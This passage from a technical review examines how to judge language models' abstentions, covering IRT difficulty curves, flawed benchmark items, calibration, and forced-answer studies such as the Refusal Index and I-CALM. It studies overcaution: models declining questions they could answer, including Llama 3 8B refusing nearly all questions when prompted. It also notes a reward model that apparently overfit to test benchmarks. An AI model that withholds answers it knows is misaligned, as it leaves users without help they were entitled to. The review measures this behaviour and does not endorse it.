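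Fitting the ceiling freely and looking for low values works less well. The free fit gave almost two thirds of the items a ceiling of practically 1, so the ceiling can't be used to rank them. The fit also sometimes settled on a poor solution. One mislabelled item got a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly odd, although the falling curve explained its answers better than the rising one.

The falling curve fit better for 874 items. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. Among the 200 most suspect items, excluding those that were a matter of taste, 95% were mislabelled. Much of this signal is available without IRT, since ranking items by how often the ten strongest models gave an answer other than the key reached 91.5%.

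Both percentages depend on GPT-5.4's judgment of which keys are wrong. Nobody could check 20,000 items by hand, so GPT-5.4 decided after reading arguments from models on both sides. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel of 114 hardly changed the ranking. But if strong models share a misconception, they will reject a correct key together, and a strong model judging the dispute may well agree with them.

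GPQA shows this danger. Experts wrote its questions and two other experts had to answer each correctly, so Land and Bikel treated all its keys as right. The method still flagged 6 of 165 items. On these, weak models seem to answer almost at random, while strong ones converge on a plausible wrong option. A wrong key produces the same pattern. A strong model that abstained on such an item gave up a right answer if the key is wrong, but avoided the mistake its peers made if the key is right. These cases look the same in the response matrix, so someone who knows the subject has to look at the question.

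The problem is much smaller for factual questions than for judgments of quality. Only 32 (0.5%) of the 6,322 items fitted from the three factual benchmarks were flagged, compared with 6.6% of the items that compare replies. However, Land and Bikel found that later benchmarks had copied mistakes from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, sometimes in many variants. A copied error adds a group of related items to the matrix as well as a set of wrong keys.

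A model can also agree with the wrong keys. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (a model that scores other models' replies during training), agreed with 78% of the flagged keys on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have been trained on the test data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. If the response matrix were scored with wrong keys, the model would get credit for answers that better models rightly rejected.

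### Detectors that assume one ability

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use correlations between items to find flawed ones. Benchmarks are usually reported as a single average score. If that score captures all the information in the answers about a model, the Rasch model must hold. The chance of success on every item then rises with the same ability, so no two items should be negatively correlated. The researchers therefore treated items with unusually low or negative correlations with the others as suspect. They had the 50 most suspect items from each of nine benchmarks reviewed, mostly by specialists such as doctors and a native speaker of Thai. Up to 84% of the items reviewed from a benchmark were flawed.

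Many of the flaws came from the automatic grader rather than from wrong keys. Of the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were invalid as scored, 28 of them because of the grader. In one case it accepted "7" as a price but rejected "$7.00". These errors affected some models much more than others, depending on how they write numbers. An earlier revision of GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest. A curve fitted before that correction would have made DeepSeek-R1's abstentions look justified on questions it could easily answer.

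Some medical questions referred to a photograph or chart that the benchmark did not include. Declining is the best response to these, but a model that guesses the option in the answer key is scored as correct. If enough models guess well from the rest of the text, the curve will make declining look like a mistake.

The method needs a varied pool of models. On GSM8K, the share of true flaws among the 50 most suspect items rose as Truong and colleagues added models and developers. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Land and Bikel's method still performed well with half of its 114 models, but precision in the top 100 fell from 98% with the full panel to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven.

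*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) evaluates items without fitting an IRT curve. For each pair of items, the method finds the never-decreasing function of one item's score that best predicts the other's, and records the share of variance it explains, with a sign for the direction of the relationship. For right-or-wrong answers, this signed share is close to a squared correlation that keeps its sign. An item's coefficient is the average of its signed shares over all the other items. A low coefficient means that scores on the item are, on average, weakly or negatively related to scores on the other items.

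They measured how well the new coefficient separates bad items from good ones by AUC, here the chance that a random bad item ranks as more suspect than a random good one. The coefficient scored 0.91 on high-school mathematics, 0.87 on GSM8K and 0.86 on five MMLU subjects. The two-parameter slope scored 0.71, 0.87 and 0.84, so the coefficient was clearly better on only one of the three sets. Ordinary correlation scored 0.89, 0.87 and 0.87, within 0.02 of the coefficient on every set. These results may also overstate the accuracy of all methods of this type, because some labels came from the *Fantastic Bugs* reviews, where experts checked items that a correlation method had already picked out.

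All three detectors assume that one ability dominates. Land and Bikel use a single θ across all their benchmarks and say that this may be too strict for specialised models. Truong and colleagues show that sound items can be negatively correlated if they draw on different abilities. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue advise analysing each topic separately when a test is strongly mixed.

Flags should therefore lead to a review rather than automatic deletion. Deleting every flagged item removes good questions about specialised knowledge along with the broken ones. The remaining matrix will then fit a single ability better than the full set did, and a later check will make the assumption of a single ability look more convincing than it should.

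## Prediction tests: how well the fitted scale foretells single answers

Uneven abilities, related models and wrong answer keys all make the predicted chance of success wrong. Researchers can measure that error directly by testing the curve's predictions on answers left out of the fit. To judge whether a model was right to abstain, we need a probability for that model on that item, accurate enough to fall on the right side of the answering threshold. Often no model will have answered the item before, because users don't take their questions from benchmarks.

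### Three prediction tasks

A hidden cell in a response matrix is the easiest answer to predict, because the fit can use the same model's other answers and other models' answers to the same item. A new model adds a row, and although the item difficulties are available, researchers have to estimate the model's ability from a few answers or from facts about how its developers built it. A new item adds an empty column, so researchers have to guess its difficulty from its text.

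The first or second kind of prediction is enough to decide whether a model should abstain on a benchmark question that other models have answered, but deciding this for a user's own question requires the third kind.

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder each step is on four coding benchmarks. The test takers are agents, each made up of a language model and a scaffold, which is the software that lets the model run commands and edit files. An agent's ability is the sum of one number for the model and one for the scaffold. The table gives the AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure) for their best predictor.

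| What is new | Simple baseline | IRT with features | IRT fitted to all the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pairing of model and scaffold | 0.84–0.85 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Tasks from a familiar benchmark | 0.66–0.73 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.92–0.95 |
| A whole benchmark | 0.57–0.64 | 0.70–0.74 | 0.91 |

The last column is a ceiling and not a prediction, because that fit had already seen the answers.

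Most of the predictive power behind the first row's high score comes from knowing which tasks are hard, since a baseline that uses only each task's success rate among other agents already reaches about 0.85. The fitting data also included each "new" agent's model with other scaffolds and its scaffold with other models. An untested model would have no ability estimate.

For new tasks, the predictor could also use the reference solution, the tests and the surrounding code, which factual questions don't have. When Ge and colleagues gave a language model only the problem statement to rate, the AUC on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects, fell from 0.845 to 0.786.

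### Filling gaps in a known matrix

In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues ran the hidden-cell test on data from HELM, Stanford's public collection of model evaluations. The data covered 172 models and 217,268 questions in 22 datasets. They hid 20% of the filled cells and fitted a Rasch model with a single ability per model. Averaged over the datasets, the AUC was 0.85 on the cells used for fitting and 0.83 on the hidden ones, so there was little overfitting. Giving each model a separate ability for each dataset raised the AUCs to 0.89 and 0.87.

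They also tried predicting each answer from simple averages, and concluded that much of the predictive power comes from question difficulty and less from model ability. They attributed this to the data having over a thousand questions per model.

HELM has since adopted the method. According to Stanford's summary of *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, anyone can download the fitted difficulties for the 22 datasets and use them to give a new model an adaptive test. In the same summary's results for Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, Rasch ability correlated at 0.99 with the plain average score, and both measures ranked the models in the same order.

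That result suggests the software works, but it is nearly inevitable. Rasch ability depends only on the number of right answers, so when all models answer the same questions, θ is the average score on a different scale. An item's difficulty is likewise a rescaled version of the share of models that got it right. With a complete matrix, the P that we would use to judge an abstention therefore combines two simple averages. IRT is more useful when models have answered different questions.

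### What a high AUC can hide

Suppose a strong model gets 90 of 100 items right and a weak one gets 30, and we give every answer from the strong model a 90% chance of being right and every answer from the weak one a 30% chance. These predictions use no information about individual items. Still, 90 of the 120 right answers come from the strong model and 70 of the 80 wrong answers come from the weak one, so a random right answer usually has a higher prediction than a random wrong one. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.81.

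Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, explain why this happens. Take a random success, by a model of ability θ₁ on an item of difficulty b₁, and a random failure, with θ₂ and b₂. Under the Rasch model,

AUC = P(θ₁ − b₁ > θ₂ − b₂) = P(θ₁ − θ₂ > b₁ − b₂).

If every item has the same predicted difficulty, the right-hand side of the second inequality is zero and the AUC is P(θ₁ > θ₂), the chance that the success came from the more able model. The AUC can therefore be high even though the predictions don't distinguish between items.

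They tried this on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks for agents, keeping the fitted abilities and changing only the difficulties:

| Difficulty given to each task | AUC |
|---|---|
| Its own fitted difficulty | 0.937 |
| The average for its benchmark | 0.806 |
| The same constant for every task | 0.715 |
| Another task's difficulty, at random | 0.610 |

The top figure comes from the same answers used for fitting, so it too is an upper bound. An AUC of 0.8 on such data might mean that the predictor distinguishes hard tasks from easy ones, or only that it identifies which benchmark each task belongs to.

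The 0.83 for HELM is an average over datasets, so differences in difficulty between datasets shouldn't inflate it, but differences in strength between models can. Those differences don't help when we judge one model's abstentions.

Computing the AUC separately for each model solves that problem, but the result no longer depends on the model's ability, θ, because the Rasch curve ranks the items for a single model only by difficulty. Adding 1 to θ would raise a prediction of 40% to 64% and, at t = 0.5, change the predicted answer from wrong to right, but the AUC would stay the same. So a good AUC for one model shows that the scale has the items in roughly the right order for that model, but not where in that order the model's knowledge ends.

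### A new model on known items

The most relevant evidence comes from a smaller experiment by Truong and colleagues, who drew two separate sets of 50 questions, estimated a model's ability from the first set and predicted its answers on the second. The AUC was 0.78 on average, compared with 0.50 for predictions from the model's average score. The average score gives every question the same prediction, so its AUC for a single model must be 0.50, however accurate the average is. The contrast is therefore not evidence that average scores don't generalise, though Truong and colleagues take it as such. The 0.78 is still informative, because differences between models can't have inflated it. It means that when a model gets one question right and another wrong, the one it got right has the lower estimated difficulty nearly four times in five.

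They also predicted a model's ability from its training compute, without using its answers, and got an AUC of 0.82 on held-out data. Either training compute predicts ability quite closely, or errors in θ barely affect AUC. The arithmetic above supports the second explanation, at least in part.

The order of difficulty seems to carry over to new models. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted Rasch models to six benchmarks, each with answers from over 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and sorted the questions into ten equal groups by difficulty. They then tested Qwen3 models, which were not used in the fit, and found that accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. But these are average accuracies over groups of about 75 to 1,200 questions. A model could follow the trend and still know many facts in the hardest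 group.

A test against a rival method points to a different limit. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, predicted a new model's total score on a benchmark from its answers to a few questions. Their own method uses the stored answers of earlier models. It converts each answer into a list of numbers, places models that answer alike close together, and estimates the new model's score from its position. They left the new model's whole family out of the reference data. With 64 questions, the average errors were:

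| Benchmark | Rasch model | Stored answers | New model's average on the 64 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.048 |
| Medical exam | 0.036 | 0.039 | 0.043 |
| Mathematics | 0.031 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| Translation | 0.128 | 0.016 | 0.020 |

IRT was competitive on three benchmarks but failed badly on translation, where its error was 0.133 with 16 questions, compared with only 0.049 from guessing the average score of the earlier models. More data would hardly have helped, since using 64 questions only reduced the error to 0.128. The likely reason for the failure is that the translation task is scored with BLEU, which measures how far a translation's wording overlaps with a reference and can take any value from 0 to 1, whereas the Rasch model is designed for answers that are either right or wrong.

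The translation result matters little for short factual answers with a clear key, but it does matter for longer answers that earn partial credit. For those, someone would have to decide what counts as right before using a Rasch curve to interpret an abstention. All these errors are for total scores, so good results on the other three benchmarks are weak evidence of how well the scale predicts single answers.

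### Items that no model has answered

Truong and colleagues also predicted difficulty from the question's text. They ran each question and a short description of its dataset through a language model (Llama 3 8B) to get an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. A linear formula then turned the embedding into a difficulty. Predictions using these difficulties had about the same AUC as predictions using difficulties fitted to real answers, including on held-out data. Truong and colleagues conclude that new questions don't need another round of testing.

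This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a predictor could get a good AUC with rather poor difficulty estimates. Krsteski and Meyer therefore compared predicted and fitted difficulties directly, after removing differences between benchmarks. Their fullest set of features, which included how uncertain several small models were about the text, gave a rank correlation of 0.399 (1 would mean identical orders). On benchmarks the predictor had not seen, the correlation was 0.225. Text length alone gave 0.086, and 0.101 on new benchmarks. An embedding alone gave 0.107, but only 0.017 on new benchmarks, where it was nearly useless. In a variant of the test, the predictor put two tasks from the same benchmark in the right order 68% of the time, or 60% if the benchmark was new, compared with 50% for random guessing.

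These were long tasks for agents, and the difficulty of a plain question may be easier to predict from its text. But a correlation of 0.4, though useful for arranging tasks in a rough order, is almost useless for judging whether a model should have answered a particular one. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 and we treat 0.4 as an ordinary correlation, knowing the prediction reduces the standard deviation of an item's difficulty only to √(1 − 0.4²), or 0.92. For an item whose predicted difficulty equals the model's ability, difficulties within two standard deviations of the prediction put P between 14% and 86%. Without the prediction, the range would be 12% to 88%.

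#### Tagging the abilities an item needs

Another way to handle a new item is to list the abilities it requires. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving. A language model tagged each question with the abilities it requires, and experts checked a sample of the tags. The researchers estimated the abilities of 41 models on 90% of a benchmark's questions and predicted the answers to the other 10%, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.89. When they estimated abilities on one benchmark and predicted answers on another, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.86. Similar schemes for physics, chemistry and computer science gave AUCs of 0.79, 0.77 and 0.78.

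Standard IRT with one ability inevitably scored an AUC of 0.50. The researchers computed the AUC separately for each model and gave every unseen question the same default difficulty, so each model's predicted chance of a correct answer was the same on every question. Krsteski and Meyer's constant difficulty is equally uninformative about the questions, and it scored 0.715 only because they pooled the models.

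A fairer baseline would have been a single ability plus a difficulty predicted from the same tags. Without that comparison, we can't tell why the 35 abilities work. They may capture real differences between models, such as one being good at algebra and poor at geometry. Or the tags may only identify hard questions, since multi-step problems are harder for every model. One could check by giving every model the average ability profile and seeing how far the AUC falls.

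Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that building the list of abilities takes a lot of manual work, that the tagging is partly subjective, and that benchmarks cover the abilities unevenly. Estimates for abilities with fewer than ten questions were unreliable. The test sets are also small enough that, on two of the three mathematics benchmarks, the AUC of random predictions had a standard deviation of 0.12 or 0.13. Tagging poses a further problem for factual recall, because questions about two equally obscure bridges would get the same tags even if the model knows only one of them.

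#### Difficulty as people see it

When a model abstains on a question that looks easy to a person, that impression is a poor guide to how hard the question is for the model. Kordi and colleagues compared their fitted difficulties with several human measures, including school grade, expert ratings, number of reasoning steps, and answer length. Most correlations were weak or negative. The highest were 0.56, for answer length on a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.49, for reasoning steps on GSM8K. Neither pattern was general, since reasoning steps correlated at −0.08 with difficulty on the competition problems, and answer length at −0.28 on MMLU-Pro.

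Predictions may improve when people define more carefully what a question demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 rubrics to rate questions from 0 to 5 on demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the task is. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. For each model, the researchers then trained a separate predictor of success on these ratings, plus one for how hard the answer is to guess. These predictors separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the best rival predictors, and their probabilities were much better calibrated. On unfamiliar benchmarks, their predictions were clearly better.

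This approach borrows from IRT but uses one model's results at a time, so the scale doesn't shift when new models are added, and an item doesn't need to be equally hard for every model. That suits a judge faced with a brand-new question. It doesn't solve the problem of the two bridges, though, because it uses only the type of question.

### Calibration near the threshold

A judge compares P with a number, so the model has to succeed on about 40% of the questions where P is 40%. The usual measure of this is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the predictions into bins, compare the average prediction in each bin with the actual success rate, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

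This measure detects the miscalibration that AUC misses, but it doesn't test whether the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a predictor can look well calibrated if it gives every item the overall accuracy, even though it can't identify which answers are wrong. If a model gets 60% of questions right and we predict 60% for each, the calibration error is zero, and at t = 0.5 we would call every abstention a mistake.

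One study, *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), does report calibration for an IRT model fit to language models. It takes the neural version of IRT by Zhou and colleagues, with 12 models and 29,309 items, and estimates how uncertain the parameters are. The method draws many plausible values for a parameter and averages the resulting predictions. On 5,000 hidden cells, the calibration error was about 0.05 to 0.07 when only ability varied and about 0.08 when only difficulty did. When difficulty and slope varied together, the error rose to between 0.18 and 0.26, and ten times as much fitting data did not reduce it.

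A calibration error of 0.05 is an average over all predictions, so some of them can be off by much more. Suppose 80% of the hidden cells have predictions close to 0 or 1 that are off by 2 percentage points, and the other 20% have predictions in the middle that are off by 20. The calibration error is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056. Almost all the debatable abstentions would be in the middle group, where the errors are largest.

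The version that allowed for uncertainty about both the models and the items was among the badly calibrated ones, with predictions squeezed towards 50%. This does little harm at t = 0.5, because a squeezed prediction usually stays on the same side of the threshold, but it can matter a great deal at t = 0.75. If the fit gives 70% where the true rate is 80%, the judge will approve an abstention on a question the model should have answered. Mandujano Reyes avoids the problem by holding the slopes fixed and letting ability and difficulty vary, but reports calibration only for each of these separately, and a judge would need it for both together.

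Nobody seems to have published how often a model succeeds on items where the curve puts its chance just above or just below a chosen threshold. The data may already exist. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues fit a version of IRT to pass rates and token probabilities instead of single right or wrong answers. Part of their data comes from 12 models that attempted 120 questions up to 2,500 times each. Such pass rates would show whether a P of 70% means success on 70% of attempts at each question or is an average over questions the model always gets right and others it always gets wrong.

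Even a curve that is well calibrated near the threshold might be wrong about the questions a model declines, because these tests check it on randomly hidden cells and models don't decline questions at random. In the earlier invented example, a model that would get 45% right overall would get only 15% right on the items it declined. A curve that was perfectly calibrated on random cells would be 30 percentage points too high on those items, and the only way to detect this is to make the model answer them.

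## Experiments that ask again after an abstention

Several research groups have collected forced answers by letting a model abstain and then asking it the declined questions again without that option. This method is the main alternative to a difficulty scale, and it doesn't require any other models.

### What the second pass adds

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, answers 800 and declines 200. When the researchers force it to answer those 200, it gets 150 wrong.

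| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, then forced | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Answered | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Total | 470 | 530 | 1,000 |

If the model had answered every question, it would have got 530 right and 470 wrong. It declined 50 of the questions it would have got right (9.4%) and 150 of those it would have got wrong (31.9%), a difference of about 22 points. If it had declined 200 questions at random, the difference would have been roughly zero, because it would have declined about 20% of each group.

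The first pass shows only that the model abstained on 20% of the questions and was right on 60% of the rest. A second model could have the same two figures but get 120 of its 200 forced answers right. Because that is also 60%, its abstentions would be no better than random.

Single-pass measures can't distinguish these two models. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centric models, uses a "non-hallucination rate", which is the share of responses without a right answer that are abstentions. Both models in the example score 200/520, or 38%. All six Jais 3 models score near the top on this measure, so they usually abstain when they don't give a right answer, but it is unknown how many right answers they withheld.

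A model can choose well which questions to decline and still decline too many or too few. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering the 200 declined questions would have lost 100 points (50 − 150), so the model was right to decline them. If a wrong answer loses only a quarter of a point, answering them would have gained 12.5 points, so declining them was a mistake.

### The Refusal Index

The 22-point difference depends partly on how often the model abstains, since a model that declines 200 questions can't catch more than 200 of its 470 errors. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, introduced the Refusal Index, which is designed to stay the same if a model merely becomes more cautious. It is the rank correlation, across questions, between a model's chance of refusing (abstaining for lack of knowledge) and its chance of being wrong. The index is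 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two chances are unrelated.

Two passes don't reveal these chances directly, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation with a Gaussian copula, which links two quantities through a pair of correlated bell curves. For the table above, the calculation goes like this:

1. Give each question two hidden scores, one for refusal and one for error. Each follows a standard normal curve, and the two have an unknown correlation ρ.
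2. Set the cut-offs from the totals. The model refused 20% of the questions, so it refuses when the first score is above 0.84. It would get 47% wrong, so it errs when the second is above 0.08.
3. Find the ρ that reproduces the overlap. If the scores were unrelated, 9.4% of the questions would be both refused and wrong. The actual figure is 15%, which requires ρ = 0.49.
4. Convert ρ to a rank correlation with (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2), which gives an index of 0.47.

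If the same model became more cautious and declined 500 questions, a ρ of 0.49 implies that it would decline 67% of the questions it would get wrong and still answer 65% of those it would get right. The difference would rise from 22 points to 33, but the index would still be 0.47.

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on five datasets. On SimpleQA, a set of short, hard factual questions, they used four first-pass prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. Across five models, the standard deviation between prompts averaged 39% of the mean for the refusal rate, 19% for accuracy on answered questions and 9% for the index. The index varied most for Gemma 3 12B, at 23%. They also sampled each question 100 times to estimate the chance of refusal directly. The index correlated at 0.85 with how well this estimate separated right from wrong answers.

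The stability of ρ across prompts is better evidence for the copula than the paper's formal test of fit. That test compared the Gaussian copula with three alternatives and favoured it on average. But once the refusal and error rates are fixed, a four-cell table has only one free number, and any copula that can produce that number fits perfectly. Changing the prompt does test the copula, because the same ρ then has to fit at several refusal rates.

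A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes a model would either always or never refuse a given question, and either always or never get it wrong. Suppose a model's chance of refusing equals its chance of error on every question, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its index is 1 by definition. But if refusals and errors are independent random draws given those chances, a third of the questions will be both refused and wrong, and the two-pass estimate will be only 0.48. Pan and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes answers partly random, and the highest score on SimpleQA was 0.52. Some of the shortfall from 1 may therefore come from noise rather than poor self-knowledge.

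They conclude that a model's family predicts its index better than its size or accuracy does. Accuracy explained only about 24% of the variance. These are some of the SimpleQA results:

| Model | Refusal rate | Refusal Index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 0.52 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 74% | 0.49 | 0.45 to 0.53 |
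| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 0.34 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Qwen3 235B | 36% | 0.33 | 0.30 to 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 31% | 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79% | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.37 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 71% | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.23 |

The Claude and GPT-4.1 pairs support the claim, but the Gemini and GLM pairs don't, since the larger model did much better in both. The Qwen models vary widely. These results suggest that training matters, but there are too few models per family to establish how much.

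The index also ranked models less consistently than accuracy did. Across eight test settings, agreement between the rankings was 0.47 for the index and 0.87 for accuracy. On this scale, identical rankings score 1, and random ones scored 0.25. After Pan and colleagues removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate, the index scored 0.49 and no other measure scored above 0.39. So the index seems to capture something separate from accuracy and refusal rate, though not very reliably.

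### I-CALM

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used forced answers to test a prompt meant to improve abstention. The prompt asks the model to state its confidence, gives the points for each outcome, and lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The *error capture rate* is the share of errors the model avoided by abstaining, and *correct answer retention* is the share of right answers it still gave. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives J, the difference calculated above (0.22 in the example).

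I-CALM was compared with two alternatives on PopQA, a set of questions, many about obscure facts. The first only told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The second ranked all the answers, including forced ones, by the model's stated confidence and kept as many of the top answers as I-CALM had kept.

| Model | Method | Answered | Errors caught | Right answers kept | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
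| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" | 29% | 88% | 47% | 0.35 |
| | Confidence ranking | 56% | 66% | 82% | 0.48 |
| | I-CALM | 56% | 64% | 81% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" | 70% | 47% | 84% | 0.31 |
| | Confidence ranking | 71% | 48% | 85% | 0.33 |
| | I-CALM | 71% | 50% | 88% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" | 0.2% | 100% | 1% | 0.01 |
| | Confidence ranking | 45% | 64% | 64% | 0.28 |
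| | I-CALM | 45% | 69% | 81% | 0.49 |

The results for Llama 3 8B show why both middle columns are necessary. When told to admit uncertainty, the model declined to answer almost every question, including all the ones it would have got wrong.

Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved J by 28.7% on average over confidence ranking. That average combines an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini, a 16% gain for Gemini and a 78% gain for Llama, so it mostly reflects Llama, a small, old model. Tests on 15 combinations of model and dataset give broader support. In 14 of them, I-CALM had a higher J than two simpler prompts that also asked for confidence and announced points but left out the principles. The models' underlying accuracy changed little, so the improvement came mainly from better choices about which answers to give.

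A high J did not mean that the models followed the scoring rule. Under the rule in the prompt, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.4, so answering has the higher expected score only if P − (1 − P) > 0.4, which means P above 70%. When the models chose to answer, they were right 65%, 68% and 49% of the time, in the order of the table. They averaged 0.34, 0.37 and 0.21 points per question, less than the 0.40 they would have earned by always abstaining.

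The size of the penalty made little difference either. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, which pushed the answering threshold above 99%. GPT-5 mini caught 47% of its errors, compared with 48% before.

### Separating knowledge from self-knowledge

Signal detection theory, long used in psychology, separates how well an observer can distinguish two states of the world from how readily the observer reports one of them. For a model answering questions, the two states are that its answer is right and that its answer is wrong. A cautious prompt may change only how confident the model has to be before it answers, without making its confidence any more informative.

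With two-choice questions, the theory can also separate this self-knowledge from knowledge of the subject. *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats the evidence on each question as a draw from one of two bell curves, one for questions whose answer is A and one for questions whose answer is B. The distance between the curves, d, measures how well the model tells right options from wrong ones. The paper then calculates the distance that a model with ideal self-knowledge would need to produce the same pattern of confidence. The self-knowledge score is this distance divided by the actual d, where 1 is ideal.

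GPT-4 averaged 0.55, GPT-3.5 0.48 and Llama 2 70B 0.32, so among these early models the stronger ones also monitored themselves better. But the method of measuring confidence affected the score more than the choice of model did. GPT-4 scored 0.36 when the researchers asked for its confidence directly and 0.72 when they inferred it from how often repeated answers agreed.

This calculation doesn't work for open questions, because they have no A and B. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that applying it to them anyway pushes the ratio towards 1 regardless of the model's self-knowledge. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends the ratio wherever the task allows it, but acknowledges recent evidence that the ratio isn't fully independent of ability.

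Cacioli instead measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is removed by knowing the model's confidence. In the table of 1,000 questions, knowing whether the model declined would remove about 6%. Cacioli used a finer signal, the average log-probability of the words in each answer. The study tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions, with 224,000 answers in total at various temperatures. On the main set, TriviaQA, this signal removed from 15% of the uncertainty for Gemma 2 to 30% for the base version of Llama 3. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised Llama's accuracy from 48% to 74% and Gemma's from 63% to 80%.

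Cacioli has withdrawn a finding from earlier versions of the study that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. The automatic grader had often rejected right answers inside longer sentences, which penalised wordy models. After a correction, the rank correlation between accuracy and self-knowledge weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA, and it was zero on the other question set. Four models are too few for the −0.80 to mean much. Grading errors like this matter for every forced-answer study, because when the grader misses a right answer, a needless abstention looks sensible.

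#### The 20-model monitoring battery

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) reverses the usual order by having the model answer first and then decide whether to keep or withdraw its answer, so no second prompt is needed to force one. The battery has 524 items across six kinds of task. Its main measure has the same formula as J: the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn.

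Across 20 models, some of the most accurate were poor at withdrawing their wrong answers. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but ninth for self-monitoring, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for self-monitoring. Gemini 3.1 Pro, sixth for accuracy, kept nearly all its answers, whether right or wrong. The paper's abstract describes the two rankings as "largely inverted".

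The full results don't support calling this an inversion. The correlation between accuracy and the withdrawal measure was 0.16, which Cacioli calls approximately independent, whereas an inversion would make it strongly negative. GPT-5.4 nano, for instance, was near the bottom of both rankings. The paper also cites as support the inverse relationship from the signal detection study, a finding Cacioli later withdrew. The better conclusion is that accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a model recognises its own errors in this test.

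Even that may not extend to other tests. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on 1,500 MMLU questions. For the 20 models in both studies, the two measures of self-monitoring had a rank correlation of zero. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers in the battery, yet its stated confidence separated right from wrong MMLU answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.77. Three Gemma 3 models showed the opposite pattern. The atlas also reports a scoring error in earlier analyses of the battery, so the details of the battery results need some caution.

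A model's score can also improve because it has learned more facts, not because it recognises gaps in its knowledge better. The AUC rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B. But Gemma 4 had learned to answer 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 had confidently got wrong, and it was hardly less confident on those it still missed. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, was less confident than Opus 4.1 on the questions that both got wrong.

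### Forced answers or a fitted curve?

A forced answer is direct evidence about one model on one item. Unlike a fitted curve, it can reveal that the model has learned an obscure fact that most models of its ability have not. It also avoids the problem of related models, because it doesn't use data from any other model. An error in the answer key harms both methods equally.

A single forced answer is weak evidence about whether the model was right to abstain. If a model has a 26% chance of answering an item correctly, its forced answer will be right about a quarter of the time, and anyone judging by that answer would then call a sensible abstention a mistake. Over 200 declined items, lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel out, and a success rate of 25% has a standard error of about 3 points. To judge a single item, researchers would have to repeat the question, and telling a 40% chance from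 a 50% chance takes about 100 tries.

Guessing also inflates accuracy on forced answers. If the 200 declined questions in the table had four options each, blind guessing would produce 50 right answers on average, the same number the model got. The model might then have withheld no knowledge, even though it loses 9% of its right answers in the table. With a guessing rate of c, the share it knew is roughly (P − c) / (1 − c). *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* applies this correction to true-or-false questions.

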